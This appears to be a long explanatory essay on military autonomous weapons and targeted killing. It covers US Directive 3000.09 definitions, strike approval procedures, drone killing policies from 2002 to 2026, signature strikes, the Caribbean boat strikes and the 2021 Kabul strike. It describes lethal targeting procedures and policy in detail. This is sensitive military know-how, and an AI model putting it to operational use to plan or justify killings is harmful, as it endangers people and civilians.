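# Military adoption of autonomous lethal weapons: targeted killing, chains of command and human supervision

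## What is an autonomous lethal system, and how does an army authorise a strike?

An autonomous weapon system is one that, after a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets without further action by that person. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to find and attack radars. Since the early 2000s, several states have also used remotely piloted drones for targeted killing, the planned killing by a state of a particular person who is not in its custody. In those strikes, some people choose whom to kill and others approve the attack. Some analysts expect autonomous weapons to take over this work early on. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon and partly on what an army ordinarily does before a strike.

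### The American definitions

Much of the argument about these weapons relies on definitions in Directive 3000.09, a policy of the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department reissued it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, considers this its first major update.

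*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's current public text, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", where "engage" means attack. A weapon that meets this definition counts as autonomous even if it is operator-supervised, meaning that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

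Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. The department defines selection narrowly, as choosing a particular target or a particular group of targets to attack. Such a group could be one formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. As long as a person makes that choice, a semi-autonomous weapon may detect and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank those already selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

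The definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what its users intend it to do. A weapon with the software to pick its own targets could therefore enter service as semi-autonomous if its owners promise to use it that way. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, reports that only doctrine and policy keep some existing weapons in the semi-autonomous category.

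The 2023 definition refers to an "operator", where the 2012 version, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted it at the time, referred to a "human operator". The meaning is the same, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after launch. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. But "in the loop" suggests that somebody is present at the moment of attack, while a semi-autonomous missile may hit its target long after its operator launched it.

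### Three weapons

A remotely piloted drone can hold its course and altitude on its own, and some models can land themselves. The crew, who may be on another continent, watch the video, choose the vehicle or person to strike, and fire. Human Rights Watch (2023) therefore lists remotely operated armed drones among semi-autonomous weapons. If the crew guide the missile with a laser, the missile falls outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator steers manually.

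In terminal guidance, software steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has already chosen. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Just Security describes it as able to keep pursuing a selected target even when the data link failed. Nobody could then call it off, but it still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The department also treats missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target, so the legal classification of these missiles depends on how well their crews predict what the seeker will encounter.

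The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and destroys the source. Its operators decide where to send it and what kind of signal it should look for, but they do not choose the particular radar and may not know whether one is there. Because they select a type of target rather than a specific target group, Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, although in most other respects it is simpler than a modern piloted drone.

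Autonomy therefore belongs to a function, such as flying, searching, choosing targets or steering, and a weapon can have a lot of it in one function and none in another. Under the directive, only autonomy in choosing targets matters. The same machine can also change class depending on its orders. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final call to attack or abort. That would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice, even though its engineering would qualify it as autonomous. An outsider who examines a drone's wreckage may therefore be unable to tell whether it attacked autonomously.

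### The dispute of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so that the AI systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell in early September. No new text had been reported by early December, so the 2023 definitions appear to still apply.

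Just Security argues for tightening the definitions rather than replacing them, and its best example concerns a drone swarm. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches the swarm at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definitions contain no limit of time or distance that would settle whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. The commander selected a particular formation, but it no longer exists, and a drone searching the woods for any tank that might have belonged to it is doing something close to what Harpy does. The article also leaves open whether a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" could count as a target group, but the glossary is clear enough that a general class of targets does not qualify.

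A larger complaint concerns software that is not part of a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover AI that helps to plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He takes the proposal seriously because the many people on a conventional planning staff have different expertise and check one another as they work, while a model that produces the same plan offers no comparable view of how it got there.

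The complaint has force because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If a program proposes fifty buildings, an officer accepts all fifty in a few minutes, and guided bombs fly to the coordinates, the bombs are semi-autonomous because a person selected every target. This satisfies every definition in the directive, even if the program effectively made the choices. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result) and AI that controls it. The directive's definitions do not capture a shift from support to control that happens before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

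A law can regulate planning software without calling it a weapon, so the definitions are not necessarily wrong. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June 2026 that takes this approach. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would write the directive's categories into law almost word for word. It would put AI that recommends targets for lethal operations into a separate "high-consequence" class, which could not go into operational use without written approval from an official at or above the level of an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In most places, the bill replaces the directive's "individual targets" with "single targets", because elsewhere in the bill an "individual" is a human being.

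Politicians and officials disagree about how dangerous it is to revise the directive. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the department will move too fast and that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, is less concerned, because its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology and because armed forces want weapons that work. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

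The Defense Department's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. The directive allows weapons that select their own targets, though most kinds first need approval from senior officials. A department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this or use the phrase. The statement is true only if "in the loop" includes whoever launched the weapon, a definition that would cover nearly any weapon.

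### One air strike, step by step

Procedures differ between armies and campaigns, but a Western air force handles an ordinary case, such as a suspected ammunition store on the edge of a town, roughly as follows.

Analysts first have to find and identify the store. They compare satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted communications, fix its exact position, and check it against a list of places that the force may not attack, such as hospitals and schools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff devote a 230-page manual to this stage. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the manual's bold-type warning that carelessness here can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. A mistake is hard to catch later, because everyone further along works from the same file.

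Specialists then estimate the harm to civilians. They look at how close the nearest homes are, who is likely to be in them at different hours, and how far blast and fragments from a given bomb will travel. If the estimate is too high, they can change the weapon, the fuse, the angle of attack or the time of day, and calculate again.

A military lawyer, whose role is only advisory, reviews the result. The lawyer considers whether the store is a lawful military target, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the force has taken the precautions available to it.

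Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a target, and it belongs to a named rank or post. A fairly junior commander might be able to approve a strike on a lone vehicle in open desert. The required rank rises with the expected civilian harm or political sensitivity, in some cases to a minister or head of government. Targeted killings have often had their own procedures.

After the strike is approved, an aircraft crew receives clearance, confirms that it has the right building, and releases the bomb. The crew can still hold off if a bus pulls up outside. Afterwards, analysts study new imagery to judge whether the bomb hit, whether the store is out of use, whether civilians died and whether to attack again.

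This process suits a fixed target such as a building. Air forces distinguish such deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or become reachable during operations. The doctrine behind the US Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* covers both. When a rocket launcher drives out of a tunnel, staff face the same questions about identity, civilians, law and authority, but may have only minutes to answer them. Strikes on individuals fall between the two types, because analysts may study a person for months and then have little time to act when that person steps outside.

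According to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, AI has mainly affected the "find and fix" steps at the start of this sequence, before anyone authorises a strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an army demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a bigger part in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw and Amoussou (2026) summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

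Commanders insist that humans still make the decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, and Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) holds that human judgment remained central to targeting in that year's war with Iran. Manson's reporting does not contradict this, but she argues that the steps leading up to the decision now happen so quickly that people are losing the ability to check them.

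With an autonomous weapon, the machine would instead identify the particular target at the end of the sequence, after the lawyer and the commander have finished. They would approve a kind of target, an area and a period, so the estimate of civilian harm would have to cover everything that might happen within those bounds, rather than one building at one hour. The directive addresses this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or request input from an operator.

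### Rules and styles of command

Strike approval also depends on rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against whom and with whose approval force may be used. They are often stricter than the law for reasons of policy. For example, a government that wants fewer strikes, or wants to avoid embarrassing ones, can require approval from a higher-ranking officer without changing its weapons.

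The other is the style of command. Under mission command, superiors set the aim and subordinates choose the means; NATO's definition uses the phrase "clear intent with decentralised execution". The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals, on one account, adopted it because battles had become too fast and too spread out to direct from the centre. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on mission command and AI, makes the fair criticism that NATO's wording leaves out the need for superiors to delegate the choice of how to act. If they delegate only execution, the term means almost nothing, since subordinates carry out orders in the Russian army too.

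Under centralised control, senior commanders decide on individual actions. The article calls the Russian version "detailed command" and describes centralisation and decentralisation as ends of a spectrum along which commanders move as the mission requires. An army can therefore use both in the same week, letting a captain choose a route into a village while a general decides whether to bomb a house there.

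An autonomous weapon does not fit either style of command well. It resembles a subordinate with wide discretion, but its only guide to the commander's purpose is its software and settings. It could also appeal to a headquarters that distrusts discretion, because it will not depart from those settings on its own initiative.

It is still unclear whether targeted killing, in which the state already knows whom it wants to kill, is a likely early use for weapons that choose their own targets. It is also unclear whether the chain of command, human supervision and legal review hold back the adoption of such weapons.

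## How are targeted killings approved and carried out?

Most of the work in a targeted killing goes into deciding whom to kill. Officials may argue for weeks about whether to target one person before an attack that takes a few minutes.

The first known American targeted killing by drone outside a war zone took place on 3 November 2002, when a CIA Predator fired a missile at a car in Yemen's Marib province and killed six men. The target was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom American officials suspected of a role in the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. Another of the dead, Kamal Derwish, was a US citizen. Yemen's government had consented to the strike. Asma Jahangir, then the UN investigator of unlawful killings, called it a clear case of extrajudicial killing. The US government replied that al-Harethi was an enemy combatant in a war with al-Qaeda that was not confined to one country.

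Their disagreement was about which body of law applied. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a RAND Corporation report by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, sets out the legal questions as a series of "gates". A state must first have a right to use force in the other country, through self-defence or the host's consent. It must then ask whether an armed conflict exists, which depends on how intense and prolonged the violence is and how organised the other side is. If there is a conflict, the law of war applies, and the state may attack enemy fighters as long as it spares civilians from excessive harm. If there is none, human rights law applies, and the state may kill only to protect life and only when less force would not be enough. The host's consent settles only the first question. Heyns, Akande and colleagues point out in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework* that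 a host government cannot waive the rights of the people on its territory.

### Israel and its High Court

Israel had openly adopted the practice two years before the Yemen strike. In November 2000, early in the second Palestinian uprising, an Israeli helicopter fired missiles at the car of Hussein Abayat, a militia commander near Bethlehem, killing him and two women standing nearby. According to figures that human rights groups gave Israel's High Court, attacks under the policy had killed close to 300 members of armed groups and about 150 civilians near them by the end of 2005.

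In December 2006, the court declined either to ban the policy or to approve it as a whole. In the main opinion, its retired president, Aharon Barak, treated members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. But he read that period broadly, so a member of an armed group who carries out repeated attacks does not regain protection by resting between them.

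Barak then set conditions. The army must have strong and convincing information about who the person is and what they have done, and it bears the burden of proof. It may not kill someone it could arrest without too much risk to its soldiers or bystanders. The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage. Afterwards, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and what happened in the attack.

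The arrest condition is stricter than the law of war, which usually lets a soldier shoot an enemy fighter without first trying to capture him. Barak thought it practical mainly in territory that Israel occupied, where its forces could reach suspects. The ruling's weakness is that the army applies the first three conditions itself, in secret and before anyone can object. In 2008 the newspaper Haaretz published army documents suggesting that commanders had approved killings in the West Bank where arrest was possible, which the army denied.

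American judges have imposed no such conditions. In 2010 a federal court dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen killed by a drone in Yemen the following year. The American rules on who may approve a killing are therefore presidential policy, which the next president can replace.

### The procedure of 2013

President Obama's administration wrote the most detailed version of those rules, known as the Presidential Policy Guidance. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes and captures outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". Commanders in areas of active hostilities followed ordinary military procedures. The government released a censored text in 2016.

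Before anyone proposed a person to target, the agency that wanted to carry out strikes (in practice the Defense Department or the CIA) had to write an operational plan. The plan stated the aims, the legal basis, how long the authority would last, and which aircraft could watch and strike. Lawyers and two committees of senior officials reviewed the plan, and the president decided whether to approve it.

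An agency could then nominate a person under the plan once its chief lawyer had confirmed that the person was a lawful target. Its staff compiled a profile from all the relevant intelligence and had to record gaps and contradictory reports as well as supporting evidence. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from across the government, wrote a separate assessment. Lawyers at the National Security Council and the Justice Department joined the legal review. If the person was American, the Justice Department also had to analyse whether the killing would be constitutional.

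The complete file went to the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main security departments and agencies. They had to consider whether they could conclude "with confidence" that the person posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, taking into account any credible contrary information. They also discussed whether anything short of killing would reduce the threat, what the political consequences would be, and whether the person would be more valuable as a prisoner.

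The department heads then took positions on the nomination. If they all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after making sure that the president knew of it, but could not delegate the decision. The president decided if the target was American or if the department heads disagreed. Under these rules, the president therefore approved every plan but did not have to approve every target, contrary to popular belief.

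Approval only made a person eligible to be targeted. At the time of the strike, the agency still needed "near certainty" that the right person was there and that the attack would injure or kill no non-combatants. It also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed. Within 48 hours of the strike, it had to send the White House a preliminary account of the operation, including how many people it thought it had killed.

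The guidance gave "near certainty" no numerical value and left the agencies to write their own procedures for assessing it. The standard also depended on who counted as a non-combatant. The guidance excluded from that category anyone who could lawfully be attacked as part of an enemy force, so the deaths of men around a target did not breach the standard if analysts judged that they belonged to his group.

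The procedure was slow because it gave many people a chance to object. Most of them read the same profile, though, and few could test the intelligence behind it. The main protections against an early mistake in the file were the Counterterrorism Center's assessment and a yearly review of every approved name, but both drew on the same pool of intelligence.

### Who has held approval since 2017

Under the first Trump administration, the White House stopped reviewing individual nominations. Under its *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), an agency instead submitted "operating principles", which could cover a single operation or a persistent campaign. The proposal had to state the expected pace of strikes and the level to which the agency would delegate approval, but it did not have to distinguish named leaders from other targets. The president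 had to approve any campaign against a group that no earlier proposal covered, as well as proposals in some other cases that are redacted. Otherwise, the deputies' agreement was enough.

The rules kept the near-certainty standard for non-combatants, but the released text hides how sure an agency had to be that its target was present. The deadline for reporting back changed to 14 days after an operation or campaign ended. The rules applied wherever the United States conducted such strikes abroad. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* criticises removing the old boundary around areas of active hostilities, because this made it less clear which legal limits applied where.

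In October 2022 President Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* moved approval up to the president, who had to approve both a plan for each country and each named target. An agency that wanted to attack anyone else needed a "variance", which the president also had to approve, either case by case or in advance within a country plan. A name stayed approved until the next yearly review, and an agency could attack that person without asking again if it met the other conditions. Forces under attack could defend themselves without these approvals. Kokotakis (2023) summarises the policy less exactly, as a rule that drone operators must obtain the president's permission to strike suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria.

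Biden's rules lasted a little over two years. President Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the following month, at a meeting with American commanders for Africa, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the limits on strikes and widened the range of people who could be targeted. A defence official told Air Force Times (2025) that high-ranking officers could now attack without White House approval if the targets were already officially designated as terrorists. Commanders had complained that the White House took so long to approve strikes that targets got away.

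The 2017 rules appear to remain in force as of early December 2026. Because the government normally designates organisations, approving one group can now allow attacks on many of its members, and officers choose which ones. The exact rank that holds engagement authority in each country is secret. Over thirteen years, the decision to target a particular person moved from department heads to the agencies, then up to the president, and then down to commanders. The drones and their crews worked in much the same way throughout.

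### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people chosen for their pattern of behaviour. The CIA began using them widely in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008. The pattern might be armed men crossing the Afghan border at night, or trucks coming and going at a compound that analysts had linked to al-Qaeda.

In a strike on a named person, analysts start with someone they have reason to target, look for that person's phone, car or house, and finally check whether the person on the screen is the one they were looking for. In a signature strike, they start with what they see, compare it with a list of behaviours they associate with fighters, and finally decide whether the match is good enough. A crew can hit exactly the people it was watching and still be wrong about who they were, because innocent activity can fit the pattern.

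This happened, by most accounts, at Datta Khel in Pakistan in March 2011, when a CIA drone killed about 40 people at an open-air meeting. American officials said at the time that those present had behaved like militants. Residents and Pakistani officials said that elders had gathered to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, with some Taliban members attending. Most men in the region carry guns and elders settle disputes outdoors, so a gathering of this kind looks much like a meeting of militants from 20,000 feet.

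Signature strikes are not automatically illegal. An army at war may fire on an enemy unit without knowing any soldier's name, and a man loading a rocket launcher can be identified as a fighter by his actions. Davis and colleagues are concerned that the behaviour may be only suspicious, without direct evidence that the person is a fighter. The 2013 guidance allowed targets other than named individuals, such as vehicle bombs and stores of explosives. The president approved a plan that described the types of target, and the agency then chose specific targets through its own internal process.

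Long surveillance does not remove the risk of killing civilians. In January 2015 the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border after watching it for hundreds of hours, without knowing exactly who was inside. Officials were nearly certain that no civilians were present. The strike killed two aid workers, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage and had kept out of sight.

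Nobody has reliable separate figures for signature strikes. For all American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, Heyns and colleagues cite a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of at least 2,300 people killed, including 420 identified civilians, about 150 of them children. The resulting civilian share of 18 per cent is probably too low, because nobody has established the status of many of the dead.

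### The boat strikes

The largest recent American campaign of this sort began on 2 September 2025, when the United States started attacking small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that the attack of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed, and that the campaign had killed at least 246 people by the Associated Press's count. As usual, the military's announcement did not give the names or nationalities of the dead.

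Most of these attacks are closer to signature strikes than to targeted killings. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials said in a briefing they did not need to identify the people on board before attacking. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, normally cites a known smuggling route and intelligence about the vessel. The administration has offered little evidence for its claims about the people it has killed, according to an Associated Press report cited by Inquisitr, so outsiders cannot judge how often the suspicion was right.

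The campaign also shows that engagement authority can move within a few months. President Trump ordered the strikes under his constitutional powers, and the White House justifies them as self-defence. Hegseth made the first decisions himself. "I'm going to be the one to make the call," he recalled telling his staff, in remarks reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This was unusual, because a task force commander or a delegate generally holds the power to approve strikes, according to a guest on ChinaTalk's defence podcast *Second Breakfast*. The podcast's hosts and guests argued that Hegseth's role broke the impartial review of strikes. Their worry is reasonable, since anyone in the department who reviewed his decision would work for him.

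Even then, Hegseth did not control the whole engagement. On 2 September the first attack left two survivors on the burning wreck. Hegseth said he watched that attack live and then went to his next meeting (Michigan Public, 2025). Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered the further attack that killed the survivors. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley first sought advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer of the Joint Special Operations Command. The most disputed decision of the campaign therefore involved a senior officer and a senior lawyer who had time to discuss it. In a statement published by U.S. Southern Command, the Pentagon's press secretary maintained that lawyers "up and down the chain of command" had approved the strikes.

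By May 2026 the announcements credited General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, with directing the attacks (NPR, *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). This suggests that approval has moved down from the secretary to the regional commander. Hegseth still accepts responsibility for the whole campaign. After a congressman filed articles of impeachment accusing him of extrajudicial killings, Hegseth said that the president had ordered each operation and that he had then ordered it himself (Roza, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*, 2026).

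### The people behind one patrol

A drone needs a large crew on the ground. The US Air Force's basic unit is the combat air patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night and usually needs four aircraft to do so. According to Air Force figures from about 2011, one Predator patrol had a staff of 168 people. Roughly 60 of them launched, landed and repaired the aircraft at an airfield near the operation. A little over 40 ran the mission from control stations, mostly in the United States. They included pilots, operators who aimed the camera and the targeting laser, and coordinators who passed on intelligence. The remaining 65 or so watched the video, studied intercepted signals and wrote reports. A patrol using the larger Reaper needed about 180 people.

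They worked in shifts, so only some were on duty at any moment. The figures also leave out the commander who approved a strike, the lawyers, and the analysts elsewhere who compiled the target's file. Some analysts expect armed forces to automate the practice, partly because watching requires so many people.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport gate. Intelligence reports in the following days warned of another attack, and some mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

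On the morning of 29 August, drone crews saw a white Corolla near a building that analysts had linked to Islamic State. They followed it for about eight hours, using as many as six Reapers. The driver made several stops, picked up and dropped off other men, and collected a bag. In the afternoon he and others loaded heavy containers into the boot. The people watching thought each step was consistent with preparing a car bomb.

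The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. He was taking colleagues to and from work. The bag appears to have held a laptop. Security-camera footage that The New York Times later obtained showed him filling the containers with water to take home.

Late in the afternoon Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his family's house, a few kilometres from the airport. The commander of the strike cell, the team running the operation, approved an attack in self-defence, which did not require the nominations and committees of a planned killing. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, later said the cell had worked to a standard of "reasonable certainty", which is lower than near certainty. A Reaper fired one Hellfire missile, which killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

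For more than two weeks the Pentagon defended the strike. Officials pointed to a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb, though investigators later thought a gas tank had probably caused the explosion. On 17 September McKenzie acknowledged that all ten people killed were civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and presented his findings in November. He found no violation of law and called the strike an honest mistake caused by errors in carrying out the procedure, poor communication and confirmation bias. The team had started with an expectation about a white Corolla and interpreted eight hours of ordinary errands to fit it. Said also found that the video showed a child in the courtyard about two minutes before the launch. He thought the child was easy to miss in real time, but no one watching had the task of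 looking for reasons to stop.

Ahmadi's killing had almost everything people usually mean by close human supervision. Trained staff watched him for a working day, a person identified him as the target, a commander with the proper authority approved the attack, and a crew fired the missile. Watching him longer made the mistake worse, because each stop he made seemed to add evidence while nobody tested the assumption behind it. Supervision did leave two minutes to call off the attack, which might not have been possible with a weapon already released to find its own target.

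The circumstances were exceptional because the team expected another bombing at any moment, three days after the last one, and had no time to build the kind of file that the 2013 guidance required. A slower process might well have discovered where Ahmadi worked. But the 2015 strike that hit the hostages also failed, even though it followed far longer surveillance and was not comparably rushed.

Said's main recommendation was to put a "red team" in the strike cell, a few people whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. He also wanted everyone involved to see the same information, and a better check for civilians before launch. These changes would add people to a process that already involved many, on the theory that the Kabul cell had enough observers but lacked a dissenter.

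## Does targeted killing lead naturally to autonomous weapons?

A state that kills chosen people from the air already has armed drones, a list of targets and a theory of why the killings are worthwhile, so letting the aircraft make the final choice can look like a small step. In *The evolution of targeted killing practices* (2017), Haas and Fischer, security researchers at ETH Zurich, argued more carefully about how targeted killing and autonomous weapons might be combined.

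### Haas and Fischer's forecast

Their argument depends on a military theory that Western forces already held. *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* (Senn and Troy, 2017) describes it as effects-based operations. Planners who follow it picture the enemy as a network and assume that removing its central nodes, most obviously its leaders, will badly weaken or collapse it. The theory applies to regular armies as well as terrorists, since a general staff also has central nodes.

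Haas and Fischer then consider a new capability, autonomous armed aircraft. They argue that armed forces which already believe in striking leaders may use these aircraft to do so well beyond counter-terrorism, including against other states. Such killings could escalate a crisis and further weaken the norms that limit the use of force. Haas and Fischer doubt that international regulation will prevent this. They put more weight on political and military leaders' insistence on centralised control of operations, which they think might reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

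Haas and Fischer argue that autonomous weapons would lead to more targeted killing. Their argument does not show that targeted killing will lead armies to adopt autonomous weapons. Even if they are right, armies might first use these weapons for something else.

As Haas and Fischer expected, existing ideas about striking leaders seem to carry over to conflicts between states, but so far this has not required autonomy. An American drone flown by a crew killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. *Article 51 self defence against individuals* reports that Ukrainian forces, acting on American intelligence, have systematically targeted particular high-ranking Russian officers. A guided missile is enough to hit a headquarters whose position the attacker knows.

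The theory that killing leaders weakens an enemy may be wrong. Senn and Troy's review lists studies which found that it damages the enemy's capabilities, and others which found that it has no effect or even makes the enemy more determined. Governments have kept killing leaders while scholars argue, so the dispute is little help in predicting what armies will do next.

Centralised control is also a less dependable restraint than it may have looked in 2017. In their notes, Haas and Fischer mention early signs of a looser procedure under the first Trump administration, and American presidents have since moved approval of drone strikes to the White House and then back to commanders.

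### Norms that nobody decided on

Haas and Fischer expect norms to weaken. Bode (2023) explains in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* how that can happen without any government openly choosing it. She uses "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, including what people have come to see as normal. States can change such an understanding by arguing publicly for a new one, or by designing and using weapons in a certain way for long enough, often out of public view.

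Attitudes to targeted killing changed mostly through open argument. Before September 2001 most states, including the United States, publicly condemned it. The American and Israeli governments then defended it as self-defence. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that justice had been done. Many other governments stayed silent, and lawyers disagree about whether silence amounts to consent. Bode considers the change incomplete. She names only eight states that regularly carry out such killings, and she finds growing acceptance only where the target does not belong to a state, citing the controversy over Soleimani's death as evidence of that limit.

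Human control over weapons changed with much less discussion. States have used air defence systems with automated targeting since the 1970s, and at least 89 states now operate them. Bode and a colleague catalogued 28 such systems and studied in detail four that had shot down airliners or friendly military aircraft. They found that operators had turned from active controllers into passive supervisors who no longer understood how the systems produced their results and whose final say was often meaningless. Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons mostly ignore these systems or cite them as examples of good human control. Bode concludes that a much reduced human role has become acceptable without debate.

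If Bode is right, armies grew used to weak human control through air defence, while targeted killing changed ideas about whom a state may kill. An army could combine the two, but she does not document a case where one led to the other. Her evidence also shows only what armed forces tolerate when the target is an incoming missile or aircraft, and they might not tolerate the same weak control when the target is a man in a car.

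In targeted killing, she instead expects AI to be used to analyze drone video and other sensor data. The US Air Force's main system for processing this data needs large numbers of analysts, and she thinks the pressure is to automate their work.

### A human decision close to the killing

In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, a chapter finished in 2013, O'Connell proposes a treaty to stop such norms from forming. Under her proposal, a human would have to make the decision to kill at or very near the time of lethal impact.

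Other lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, had argued that no new rule was necessary because people will always build and program the weapons, and so will always be involved in the decision. O'Connell replies that somebody who writes a targeting program months before an attack has no meaningful part in the killing, because that person cannot know whether it will be necessary when it happens. She accepts that computers may one day do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, but objects that they will still lack a conscience and that nobody can hold them accountable, since the law on killing requires intent, which software does not have.

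O'Connell suggests a flexible rule that would require more time for a single enemy combatant and less for a squadron of attack drones. She would allow defensive systems such as Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, to be more automatic, provided they operate over the state's own territory or the high seas. Landmines would fail her test, and so might intercontinental missiles, which nobody can recall after launch and which she thinks states might have to modify.

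Under her proposal, the killing of one chosen person is the case that most needs a late human decision. A strike by a piloted drone already includes one, because the crew fires only moments before the missile lands. (O'Connell considers many of these strikes illegal on other grounds, because states may use missiles only in the fighting of an armed conflict.) A late decision can still be bad, as it was in Kabul, but an army would presumably want something in return for giving up the chance to stop a strike.

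### What autonomy is good for

Autonomy at the moment of attack helps most when a person has too little time to decide, when the radio link to that person fails, or when there are more targets than the staff can deal with.

Missile defence is the clearest example of too little time for a person to respond. A missile skimming the sea may come over the horizon little more than a minute before it hits the ship. The Phalanx gun on American warships can therefore find a missile, track it, fire, and check the result by itself. Heller (2023) cites it as an autonomous weapon that armed forces have long used for defence. The final stage of a targeted killing can also be rushed, but officials have usually chosen the person long before. The crew only has to recognise the target, look for bystanders and fire. If the target drives off, terminal guidance can follow the car.

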